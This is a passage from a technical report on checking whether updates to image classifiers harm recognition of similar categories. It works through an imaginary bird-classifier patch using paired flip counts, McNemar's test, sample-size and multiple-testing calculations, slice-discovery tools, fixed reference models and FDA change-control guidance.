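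The loss of coverage persisted in 2023, when Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill repeated the test with 44 images for the *New York Times* article *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*. Google Photos found no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys, and this time it also missed the baboons and orangutans in the set. It did find lemurs. Apple's photo program behaved in much the same way. The two tests used different pictures, so the missing baboons could mean that Google had widened the block or that the program failed on those photographs. Neither group of testers could see the logits, and the search would return no results with either explanation.

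### Other deployed classifiers

There is even less public evidence from other systems. MegaDetector, a widely used program for camera-trap photographs, only separates animals, people and vehicles, so an update can't make it confuse two species. SpeciesNet, Google's classifier for the same kind of photograph, does name species, but there appears to be no published species-by-species comparison of its releases. Similar comparisons also seem to be missing for popular plant and bird identification apps and for medical imaging products. In medical imaging, the equivalent problem would be an update that finds more of one kind of skin tumour but starts to miss a similar kind.

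The lack of reported problems from these developers is weak evidence that their updates are safe. iNaturalist publishes more than most, but its release figures would not have revealed the hard-clam problem if a user who happened to know clams hadn't reported it.

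## How can one update be tested for damage to neighbours?

A team can run the old and new classifiers on the same fresh photographs of a few species chosen in advance, then compare their answers on each one. For example, suppose a team has updated a 200-species bird classifier to recognise Song Sparrows better.

### Choosing the neighbours

The team should choose the neighbours before it trains the patch. For each of the other 199 species, it averages the probability that the old model gives Song Sparrow on that species' photographs. If the average is 9% for Savannah Sparrow and 0.01% for a gull, Savannah Sparrow is the closer neighbour, even if the model never labelled either bird a Song Sparrow. These averages are more informative than the old model's confusions, because a species with 30 photographs may show no confusions by luck.

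Feature distances can identify neighbours that the probabilities do not. The team averages the old model's features over each species' photographs and computes the cosine between each average and the Song Sparrow's. Two species can have similar features and still be easy for the old model to separate, because training has adjusted their weight vectors to pick out a small difference. A patch that moves those weight vectors can make the model confuse the two species.

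Field guides and experienced birdwatchers supply look-alikes without relying on the old model. They might add the female Purple Finch, a streaky brown bird from a different family. The team combines the three lists and keeps ten neighbours. It also picks a few gulls and terns for comparison.

The team should test neighbours on different photographs from the ones used to choose them. If the team picks a species because the old model got many of its photographs wrong, some of those errors were probably due to chance. Any new model will therefore tend to do better on the same photographs, which can hide damage from the update.

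### Collecting the photographs

The test photographs should be new to both models and vary as the birds do. Song Sparrows are dark in the Pacific Northwest and pale in the southwestern deserts, and young sparrows in late summer look different from adults in spring. With 200 photographs per species, the team could take 25 from each combination of four regions and two seasons, and include birds seen from behind or partly hidden by grass. Twenty-five photographs are too few to test each combination separately, but the breakdown can show whether most of a loss comes from one region.

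Experts should label the photographs without seeing either model's answer. Each photograph should also show a different bird. If the answers for six photographs of the same sparrow all change from right to wrong, that is closer to one piece of evidence than six.

Daga and Ramu dealt with a related problem in their retinal scans, which included 2,064 images from 820 patients. When they assigned images to the training and test sets at random, more than three quarters of the test images came from a patient who also had an image in the training set. Splitting by patient instead changed accuracy by at most half a point, less than the variation between runs. This suggests that the overlap had little effect on average accuracy, but several frames of one bird are still not independent in a test of flips.

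### Comparing the answers photograph by photograph

Each photograph has one of four outcomes, which Benkert and colleagues call both correct, both wrong, positive flip and negative flip. The table shows part of the imaginary team's results, with 200 photographs per species.

| Species | Both right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Both wrong | Old accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
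| Song Sparrow (target) | 98 | 2 | 62 | 38 | 50% | 80% |
| Savannah Sparrow | 148 | 26 | 6 | 20 | 87% | 77% |
| Lincoln's Sparrow | 140 | 15 | 7 | 38 | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| Swamp Sparrow | 150 | 14 | 14 | 22 | 82% | 82% |
| Forster's Tern (comparison) | 145 | 11 | 10 | 34 | 78% | 77.5% |

*McNemar's test* uses only the two columns of flips. If the update made no net difference to a species, a flip would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. Savannah Sparrow has 32 flips, and 26 are negative. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about once in 1,900 sets of 32 tosses, so the p-value is 0.0005. With enough flips, a team can use a simpler formula:

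test statistic = (negative flips − positive flips)² / (negative flips + positive flips)

For Savannah Sparrow this is 20² / 32 = 12.5. Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of photographs would give a p-value of 0.009, about 17 times as high as the paired test gives. Some photographs are hard for any classifier, and with separate sets, one model might get more of them by chance. Testing both models on the same photographs largely removes this source of variation.

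Swamp Sparrow has 28 flips but no net loss, so McNemar's test shows no significant difference. The p-value of 0.13 for Lincoln's Sparrow doesn't show that the patch is safe for that species, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 0.6. A team that wants evidence of safety should decide in advance how large a loss it can accept, say 5 points, and release the patch only if the interval excludes a larger loss.

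The team needs to save both models' answers for every photograph. Daga and Ramu couldn't use McNemar's test for one of their comparisons because their earlier software had recorded only averages. They also recommend checking the code by comparing a run with itself. Here, that means comparing the old model with itself, which should produce no flips.

Benkert and colleagues point out that flips can be found without labelling every photograph. If both models give the same answer, the photograph can't be a flip, whatever the right answer is. A team with 5,000 unlabelled sparrow photographs could ask experts to identify only the few hundred on which the models disagree. Those labels are enough to count the flips for McNemar's test, but not to calculate each model's accuracy.

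### How many photographs are enough?

The number depends on how often predictions flip as well as on the size of the loss. Let a be the share of photographs with negative flips, b the share with positive flips, and d = a − b the loss in accuracy. The usual approximation for the number of photographs is

n = [z₁ √(a + b) + z₂ √(a + b − d²)]² / d²

where z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, meaning that the test would detect a loss of this size four times in five.

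If 12% of photographs are negative flips and 2% are positive flips, accuracy falls by 10 points. Testing both models on the same photographs then requires n = [1.96 × √0.14 + 0.84 × √0.13]² / 0.01, or about 108 photographs. If the old accuracy was 85%, testing each model on a separate set would require about 250 photographs per model.

But the team has ten neighbours to test. If the patch harmed none of them and the tests were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the level by the number of tests, so the threshold for each neighbour becomes 0.5%. That raises z₁ to 2.81 and n to about 184, so 200 photographs per species is a sensible number. Savannah Sparrow's p-value of 0.0005 is below the 0.5% threshold, but the 0.009 from the unpaired comparison isn't.

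| Negative / positive flips | Loss | Photographs for one neighbour | Photographs for each of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% / 2% | 20 points | 45 | 77 |
| 12% / 2% | 10 points | 108 | 184 |
| 15% / 5% | 10 points | 155 | 264 |
| 7% / 2% | 5 points | 281 | 477 |

The exact coin-toss version of the test is stricter and needs somewhat more.

CUB-200-2011 has about 30 test photographs per species, fewer than any row of the table requires. With 12% negative and 2% positive flips, the exact test at the 5% level would detect the loss in a single neighbour only about 9% of the time. A species that loses four correct answers and gains none, like the neighbours in the invented patch at the start of this report, has a p-value of 0.125. To be significant at the threshold for ten neighbours, it would have to lose nine and gain none, a 30-point drop in accuracy.

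A team that can't get more photographs can pool those from all ten neighbouring categories and run one test on the 300. This works well if the update slightly harms most of the categories, but if it badly harms only one, the other nine dilute the drop in accuracy.

### Checking every other species

The patch might also harm a species that nobody listed, so the team should test the other species too. With 199 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.00025. For a species with 30 photographs, the classifier would have to lose 13 correct answers and gain none to meet that threshold.

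Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict. The team limits the expected share of false alarms among the species it flags, rather than trying to avoid even one. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is below k × q / m, where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false alarms the team will accept. It then flags the species with the k smallest p-values.

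With 199 species and q = 10%, the limits rise in steps of about 0.0005. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0007, 0.0013, 0.0019 and 0.0060, and no later value falls within its limit. The fourth value is the last one within its limit, which is 0.0020, so the team flags the first four species. A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% would flag only the first.

Daga and Ramu used this correction when they compared ways of choosing training pictures. The smallest of their 48 p-values was 0.007, which would look convincing on its own, but the correction raised it to 0.226.

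A flag doesn't prove that recognition of a species has got worse, so the team can collect 100 or 200 new photographs of each flagged species and test again. This is far less work than doing so for all 199. The screen still has little power to detect damage to species with few photographs, so it can't replace the list of neighbours.

### Did the patch cause the loss?

McNemar's test compares two particular networks. It can show that the new release is worse at recognising Savannah Sparrows, which may be reason enough to withhold it, but retraining without the patch might have lowered accuracy just as much.

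Daga and Ramu's results show why it matters whether a test compares two networks or the methods used to train them. When they compared average results over three runs per method, no way of choosing training pictures differed significantly from uniform sampling. When they used McNemar's test to compare individual pairs of networks, five of 48 comparisons remained significant after correction, all on CUB-200-2011 and all in favour of uniform sampling. Equal numbers of flips in each direction never produce a significant result, so one network in each of those five pairs got more photographs right. These results therefore don't support Daga and Ramu's conclusion that the methods changed which images the network got right but not how many. Three runs per method were too few to show whether the method caused the difference, though it may have done so for the method that shows easy pictures first,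 which did worse than uniform sampling in all three runs.

To find out whether the patch caused the damage, the team can retrain several times with the Song Sparrow photographs and several times without them, changing the random seed each time. Everything else should match, including the number of training steps. If the patch consists only of fine-tuning on Song Sparrows, the control runs can fine-tune for the same number of steps on a random sample of the old training data. If the team releases the best of ten patched networks, it should compare that network with the best of ten controls, so that both are selected in the same way.

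Suppose five runs of each kind give these accuracies on the 200 Savannah Sparrow photographs:

| | Five runs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| With the patch data | 77, 79, 75, 78, 76 | 77% |
| Without the patch data | 85, 87, 83, 86, 84 | 85% |

The old model scored 87%, so the released patch appeared to lower the score by 10 points. The control runs also lost 2 points, which leaves an estimated effect of 8 points for the patch. The 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 10 points covers variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 200 photographs.

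Three runs of each kind are rarely enough, even if every patched run scores below every control run. Chance alone would separate the two groups completely, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. With five runs of each, that falls to one in 126, and with six, to one in 462. Complete separation with six runs of each therefore passes the 0.5% threshold for ten neighbours, without any assumption about how accuracies vary.

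The same runs can show whether the loss depends on resemblance. If the patched runs score about the same as the control runs on gulls and terns but 8 points lower on Savannah Sparrows, the patch has harmed a neighbour more than other difficult species. Another control could add the same number of new photographs of a tern instead of Song Sparrows. If accuracy on Savannah Sparrows falls in those runs too, the cause is probably the retraining method rather than the resemblance.

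### Changes that accuracy misses

The team should check which wrong answers replaced the right ones. Suppose 21 of the 26 negative flips on Savannah Sparrow went to Song Sparrow, the target of the update. That would suggest competition between the two classes, which a correction to the logits might repair. If the 26 were spread over eight species, damaged features or ordinary variation between runs would be more likely causes. The control runs are also the baseline for these counts, since the model newly mislabels some Savannah Sparrows as Song Sparrows after any retraining.

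Comparing logits can reveal damage before the model's answers change. For each Savannah Sparrow photograph, the team subtracts the Song Sparrow logit from the Savannah Sparrow logit, then compares this lead before and after the update. If the lead shrinks by 0.6 on average and the changes have a standard deviation of 1.0, the team needs about (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.0 / 0.6)², or 22, photographs to detect the shift at the 5% level with 80% power, plus a couple more because it has to estimate the standard deviation. Even CUB-200-2011 has enough photographs of each species for this test.

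A smaller lead isn't always harmful, because retraining can change the overall scale of the logits. Halving every logit, for example, would halve every lead without changing any answer. The team should therefore check whether leads between unrelated species shrank by the same proportion.

The model's probabilities also need checking. A classifier is *calibrated* if, among the answers it gives with 80% probability, about 80% are right. Average calibration can hide opposite errors in two species. Suppose the patched model's Song Sparrow answers have an average probability of 90% but only 80% are right, while its Savannah Sparrow answers have an average probability of 80% but 90% are right. If it gives both answers equally often, the average probability and the overall accuracy are both 85%, so the errors cancel. An app that hides suggestions below 85% would show too many Song Sparrows and too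 few Savannah Sparrows.

The result of this check depends on how common each species is. Suppose the patched model labels 160 of 200 Song Sparrow photographs and 24 of 200 Savannah Sparrow photographs as "Song Sparrow". With equal numbers of the two species, 87% of its "Song Sparrow" labels are correct. If Savannah Sparrows are four times as common as Song Sparrows, only 62.5% are correct. The team should weight the photographs to match how common each species is where people will use the classifier.

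### Searching for groups that nobody listed

A species-by-species table can still miss damage to part of a species, such as young Savannah Sparrows photographed from behind. *Slice discovery* tools search for groups of pictures that have something in common and that a model often gets wrong.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to turn each picture into features that can also be compared with text. Their tool, Domino, groups pictures with similar features, correct labels and model predictions, then picks a phrase that describes each group. They tested it on 1,235 cases with a known failing group, drawn from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Some groups were rare in training, some lacked a cue the model had learned to rely on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found the group in 36% of cases, and earlier tools found it in at most 23%.

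A convincing group of pictures may not reflect a real weakness in the network. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed groups of pictures to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where an object-recognition network was failing. A description counted as correct if the network's accuracy on other pictures that matched it was at least 20 points below the average for that object. The students were right 73% of the time with Domino's groups, 49% with groups from another tool, PlaneSpot, and 35% with a random selection of the network's mistakes. Only Domino was significantly better than the random selection.

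The three students who saw each group agreed on its description only a quarter of the time. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures shown were correct 60% of the time, no more often than the rest. This is probably because these tools select mistakes. Domino might collect 20 misclassified sparrows on fences even if the network recognises sparrows just as well on fences as elsewhere. So *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), which shows that its groups of faces, chest X-rays and street scenes look coherent, leaves open the more important question of whether the network does worse on other pictures that fit the same description.

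Newer tools try to describe the pictures before grouping them. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to list attributes that might cause errors, such as pose, background or lighting, and to label every picture with them. It then searches for combinations of attributes with low accuracy and drops any group with fewer than ten pictures. It found about 500 failing groups for CLIP. However, a minimum of ten is low. If a model is 80% accurate everywhere, a random group of ten pictures still has a 12% chance of scoring 60% or less. Among 1,000 such groups, about 120 would score at least 20 points below average by chance.

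*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) compared several tools on datasets with known failing groups. The table covers the ten most typical pictures in each tool's best-matching group and shows what share of them belonged to the known group. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes, such as a bird's size or wing pattern, and then chooses a category using only those attributes.

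| Tool | Network | Landbirds and waterbirds | Faces | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Ordinary | 53% | 61% | 75% |
| HiBug2 | Ordinary | 25% | 60% | 40% |
| Domino | Concept bottleneck | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| CB-SLICE | Concept bottleneck | 83% | 84% | 91% |

The 2025 tool did no better than the 2022 one on these three datasets, but it did do better in a fourth test, on handwritten digits. CB-SLICE did best, but it works only on concept bottleneck models and needs attribute labels for the training pictures. On the bird dataset, it traced one group of errors to landbirds that the model had misclassified as medium-sized. Most medium-sized birds in the training data were waterbirds. The model classified most landbirds on water backgrounds correctly, so the background alone didn't explain the failures.

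Tools that search for groups a classifier handles poorly are usually tested on problems easier than finding damage to one kind of sparrow. Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *GH-ESD* that most of the benchmarks use simplified false cues, such as a water background. The tools also look for groups with low accuracy rather than groups whose accuracy fell. If accuracy on young Savannah Sparrows drops from 98% to 85% in a classifier that averages 80%, the group is still above average. A team could instead give the tool only the negative flips (images the old model classified correctly and the updated one gets wrong), then test any group it finds on fresh photographs. *CASPER* (2026) takes changes into account when choosing groups to test, but it is designed for systems built on language models.

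### Comparing the two models directly

*Differences in Detection* (2026) compares two object detectors the way the four-outcome table compares two classifiers. It matches both detectors' results to the same labelled objects, then separates the objects that both found, only one found or neither found.

*Representational Difference Explanations* (RDX; Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) compares two models' features instead of their answers. For each picture, RDX ranks all the others by similarity in each model, then looks for groups that one model places close together and the other doesn't. It gives more weight to changes among close neighbours, so moving from 1st to 101st place counts for much more than moving from 500th to 600th.

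One test of RDX described each bird in CUB-200-2011 by a network's scores for 112 attributes, and compared these descriptions with and without the score for spotted wings. RDX produced a group in which the reduced version mixed spotted and unspotted wings. A standard method produced similar-looking groups for the two versions, and the groups were unrelated to spots. A second test compared CLIP with a version fine-tuned on iNaturalist, using photographs of four kinds of maple. Only the fine-tuned network had well-separated groups for the autumn leaves of red maples and the leaves of silver maples.

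The team could check the Song Sparrow patch by looking for groups of Savannah and Song Sparrows that were separate in the old model's features but are mixed together in the new model's. But Kondapaneni and colleagues found that only some of the differences among the maples matched differences in classification, so a change in features doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. RDX would also find no differences if the patch had changed only the last layer, because both models would have identical features even if the new one classified every Savannah Sparrow as a Song Sparrow.

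## How can damage be tracked across many updates?

A team can test every update and still let recognition of one species decline, because each loss may be too small to stop a release. Suppose the team allows each release to lower accuracy on any species by up to 2 percentage points. If eight releases in a row each lower accuracy on Savannah Sparrow by 1.5 points, they all pass, but accuracy falls from 88% to 76%.

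### Keeping a fixed version for comparison

The team can catch this by comparing each release with a fixed older version, the *reference*, as well as with the release just before it.

| Release | Accuracy on Savannah Sparrow | Change from previous release | Change from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 88% | | |
| First | 86.5% | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Second | 85% | −1.5 points | −3 points |
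| Third | 83.5% | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Eighth | 76% | −1.5 points | −12 points |

If the team also allows at most 4 points of loss from the reference, the third release fails.

The total loss also takes far fewer photographs to detect than the loss from each release. Suppose one release breaks 5% of the predictions on Savannah Sparrow photographs and repairs 3.5%. The team would need about 2,960 photographs to detect that loss, according to the sample-size formula for a single update. If 17% are broken and 5% repaired between the reference and the eighth release, the team would need only about 118.

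If the team trains every release from the same starting point, as iNaturalist did with its monthly releases, the eighth release differs from the reference by chance about as much as the first does. A gap that keeps growing therefore suggests a real loss. If the team instead fine-tunes each release from the last, chance changes in the weights can also build up and widen the gap.

Each release should be compared with a version the team picks in advance, not with the best score each species has ever had. If a species' eight scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest is on average almost 3 points above their mean, and later releases will seem to have declined by that amount.

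Negative flips don't add up over a series the way losses in accuracy do. Angioni and colleagues compared seven CIFAR-10 classifiers in every pairing, and every replacement broke some correct predictions. Three successive replacements, each with a more accurate network than the last, had negative flip rates of 3.00%, 3.58% and 2.39%, or 8.97% in total. Replacing the first network directly with the last gave only 1.66%, because some broken predictions had recovered by then and others had already been wrong in the first network. Comparing each release with the previous one therefore counts the failures that people notice along the way, while comparing the latest release with the reference shows what they have lost by the end. These networks came from separate research projects rather than a real series of releases.

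### How a test set wears out

Each time a team adjusts the next model in response to a test result, it fits that model a little more closely to the test photographs. After many rounds, the score can rise without any improvement on new photographs.

In *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) calculated how large a test set must be to stay reliable when it is reused for many updates. Continuous integration is the software practice of testing every change automatically. A team using their system, ease.ml/ci, writes a condition, such as "the new model is at least 2 points more accurate than the old one", and the system calculates how many test images that requires. It then marks each new model as pass or fail. After a planned number of uses, the team must supply a new test set, and the developers can use the old one for their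 own experiments.

The basic sizes come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of a random sample can be far from the true value. To estimate accuracy to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, a team needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

An error of 2 percentage points with a failure probability of 0.001 requires 7.60 / 0.0008, or about 9,500 images. Testing more models creates more chances for an estimate to fail, so the team has to divide δ by the number of possible models.

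| Use of the test set | Number of possible models | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 9,500 |
| 32 models, all fixed in advance | 32 | 13,800 |
| 32 models, each of which may depend on earlier answers | 2³² | 37,200 |

The last row has so many possible models because 32 pass-or-fail answers can come in 2³² different orders, and each could lead the developers to a different model. Only the logarithm of that number enters the formula, so each extra answer adds about 870 images. Collecting a fresh test set for each of the 32 models would take about 443,000. (Renggli and colleagues leave out the 2 inside the logarithm, which makes their figures slightly smaller.)

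These sizes are for one accuracy score, so a team that wants the same guarantee for a single species needs that many photographs of that species. With 200 photographs and a 5% failure probability, the formula guarantees only that one model's measured accuracy is within 9.6 percentage points of its true accuracy. After 32 models that may depend on earlier answers, the margin widens to 25 points.

Renggli and colleagues found ways to run such tests with fewer images. One is to retire the test set as soon as a model passes. Until then the developers have seen only failures, so only one sequence of results is possible and 13,800 images are enough. This suits a team waiting for a rare breakthrough, but a team that releases monthly would need a new test set almost every month.

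A team also needs fewer images when the old and new models disagree on few of them, because the difference between their accuracies then varies less by chance. If the models disagree on at most 10% of images, measuring the difference to within 1 percentage point, with a failure probability of 0.0001, takes 67,000 images for 32 dependent comparisons instead of 642,000. The team has to label only the images on which the models disagree, or about 2,200 for each new model.

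### What reuse has done in practice

The bounds cover the worst case, in which developers exploit every answer. Developers of well-known image classifiers seem to have done much less harm. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test pictures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 pictures and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet pictures. Networks that scored higher on the old pictures also scored higher on the new ones, usually by a larger margin. If the progress had come from years of reusing the old test pictures, those margins should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new pictures were slightly harder.

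*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) also found little sign of the problem in more than 100 contests on the website Kaggle, where entrants could repeatedly check their scores on part of the test data. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests this is because networks make many of the same mistakes, so testing another network reveals less about the test set than the bounds assume.

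Reusing a test set across many updates is riskier when the set is small. *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*, a research page of the US Food and Drug Administration, describes an experiment in which five kinds of learning algorithm were repeatedly modified and tested on the same fairly small dataset. Measured performance rose well above true performance. A method called Thresholdout reduced this error but made each estimate less certain. It gives developers the score from their training data unless the test score differs from it by more than a threshold, in which case it gives them the test score with random noise added.

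A test set of 30 or 200 photographs of one species is closer in size to the medical experiment's than to ImageNet's, which has 50,000 images. Suppose a team trains ten equally good versions of a patch and tests them on 200 Savannah Sparrow photographs. If, for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the photographs, the best of the ten will score about 2.4 percentage points above their average by luck. If that figure is only 2.5%, the advantage is about 1.2 points. The team can keep this luck out of its reported accuracy by choosing a version on one set of photographs and measuring its accuracy on another.

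### When the list of species changes

Scores from different releases can't be compared directly if the list of categories has changed. Schumann and colleagues give an example from text classification. Their old model sorted requests to a voice assistant into 47 categories, and the update added 13. On a test set covering all 60 categories, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 83.9%. But 742 of the 4,000 test requests belonged to categories the old model did not have. On the other 3,258, its accuracy was about 84.5%, so the 15-point gain doesn't show that the update improved recognition of any old category.

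When a species splits, the team can count either new name as correct for the old species. This makes the old and new versions comparable, but it doesn't measure whether the new one can tell the two forms apart. The team also has to decide whether to combine the forms before or after choosing the top answer. Suppose the new model gives a photograph probabilities of 30% for a pale Savannah Sparrow, 28% for a dark one and 42% for Song Sparrow. Its top answer is Song Sparrow, but the two Savannah forms together have 58%. The score should use the same rule the app uses to choose the name it shows.

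When a team merges two forms into one category, it also has to convert the old model's answers to the merged category. If the old model labeled 70% of each form's photographs correctly and gave another 25% the other form's name, its accuracy becomes 95% after the merger. Without this conversion, the team would credit the next release with a 25-point gain that came from the new category list.

A translation table is not enough when taxonomists move the boundary between two species, because only some of the photographs change species. Experts have to relabel the photographs one by one. The team should also save the old labels, so that it can score any version of the classifier under either species list.

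### Deciding whether to release

A release rule, set before anyone sees the results, states the scores a new version must reach. The conditions in ease.ml/ci use the accuracy of the old and new models and the share of predictions that changed, measured over the whole test set. A new model could therefore stay within a 10% limit on changed predictions even if it stopped recognising one of 200 species entirely. A rule for the Song Sparrow patch could instead require a gain of at least 10 points on Song Sparrow and limit the loss on each chosen neighbour to 5 points from the previous release and 8 points from the reference.

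Applying such limits to raw scores can block harmless releases, because scores can fall by chance. If an update flips 10% of the predictions on a species' 200 photographs, and each flip is equally likely to correct an error or introduce one, the species has about a one in six chance of losing more than 2 points. If ten such neighbours varied independently, at least one would exceed a 2-point limit about 80% of the time.

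Renggli and colleagues therefore test the whole confidence interval. If it lies entirely on one side of the limit, the result is a clear pass or fail. If it includes the limit, the team must have decided beforehand whether to treat the result as a pass or a fail. Treating it as a fail protects the neighbours, but a species with 30 photographs would fail almost every time. For such species, the team could ask an expert to review the flips instead.

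Software developers often keep a permanent test for every fault they have fixed. A team working on a bird classifier can do the same with photographs that users reported as misclassified and a later version classified correctly. Requiring every photograph to stay correct is too strict. If each of 100 photographs has a 5% chance of being misclassified after any retraining, all 100 will stay correct in only about one in 170 releases. Ten or more failures would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so ten is a more reasonable threshold for investigating. The team also has to keep these photographs out of the training data, or the network may memorise them.

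### Watching a release after it goes out

Before showing anyone the new model's answers, a team can run both the new and old models on every photograph people upload. This covers rare species better than releasing the new model to a small share of users. If people upload 20,000 photographs a day and 0.1% show Lincoln's Sparrow, running both models on all of them covers 20 photographs of the species a day, while a release to 1% of users covers about one every five days.

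Comparing the old and patched models' predictions can reveal signs of damage before anyone labels a photograph. Suppose the old model labels 1,000 uploads Savannah Sparrow, and the patched model changes 95 of them to Song Sparrow. If retraining without the patch changes only 30, the extra changes are worth investigating. Experts can then check the 95 to count the new mistakes and the corrections.

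A staged release, which gradually gives the new model to more users, can show how people respond to it. If the team assigns users at random, the groups using the old and new models upload photographs in the same season and include similar proportions of newcomers. Comparing these groups would have helped with the complaints about *Enoplognatha ovata* on iNaturalist, where an influx of new users may have coincided with the apparent decline.

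*Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) advises developers to record a model's performance after every change they commit. To investigate one species later, the team also needs each prediction and its logits, the saved pictures, and the versions of the model, species list, location filter and image-processing software. The iNaturalist users who lost the "mallard" suggestion needed the saved picture to trace the fault to a badly cropped copy.

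If a release causes damage, the team can return to the old model, provided it has kept the matching species list and software. Doing so also undoes the patch, and the old model can't name species added since. The team can instead undo part of the update by blending the old and new weights. Schumann and colleagues point out that a developer can adjust the blend in response to complaints without retraining. They tested only single updates, so the effect of blending over repeated releases is unknown.

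### People who have learned when to trust the classifier

A birdwatcher who has used a classifier for a year may know that it is reliable on Savannah Sparrows and stop checking those answers. New mistakes on that species then do more harm than mistakes on a species the birdwatcher always checks. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, measure how far an update preserves the answers people have learned to trust:

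compatibility = photographs both models get right / photographs the old model gets right

Compatibility equals 1 minus the ratio of the negative flip rate to the old accuracy. In the imaginary test of the Song Sparrow patch, the old model got 174 Savannah Sparrow photographs right and the new model still got 148 of them right, so compatibility for Savannah Sparrow is 85%. For Song Sparrow it is 98%.

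Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game in which people used a program's advice to spot faulty products. When an update made the program more accurate but introduced mistakes where players had learned to trust it, the players and program together did worse. Updates that avoided such mistakes improved their joint performance. The researchers also trained models with an extra penalty for new mistakes, which often reduced those mistakes with little loss of accuracy. The game had simple rules that players could learn quickly, so a birdwatcher may know a classifier's weaknesses less precisely than the players knew the program's.

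Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, found that backward compatibility fell even when the only change was the randomness in training. Training on large datasets with many wrong labels often reduced compatibility considerably while accuracy rose, and the new mistakes tended to follow the same pattern as the wrong labels. This is a particular concern for similar species, because people often mislabel one as the other.

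### What US regulators ask of medical classifiers

The FDA lets manufacturers seek approval for future updates in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

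In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to use test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from other sites. The tests should show that the device remains safe and effective across its intended patients, who may differ in, for example, race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age.

That suggests checking groups of patients separately, since an overall average could hide harm to one of them. But it is a recommendation, and FDA guidance isn't legally enforceable, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes. The general advice on populations also doesn't specifically mention similar diagnoses. A classifier could perform equally well for men and women, old and young, while missing more cases of one tumour that looks like another.

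A manufacturer's own plan is more binding. If the plan sets a minimum accuracy for each diagnosis, releasing an update that falls short would depart from the plan. The FDA says such a departure would generally put the device in breach of US law.

US law also requires a fixed reference for some new devices. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version that the FDA authorised before those changes. This stops a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for the next device. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can become a predicate, so small losses could still accumulate across clearances.
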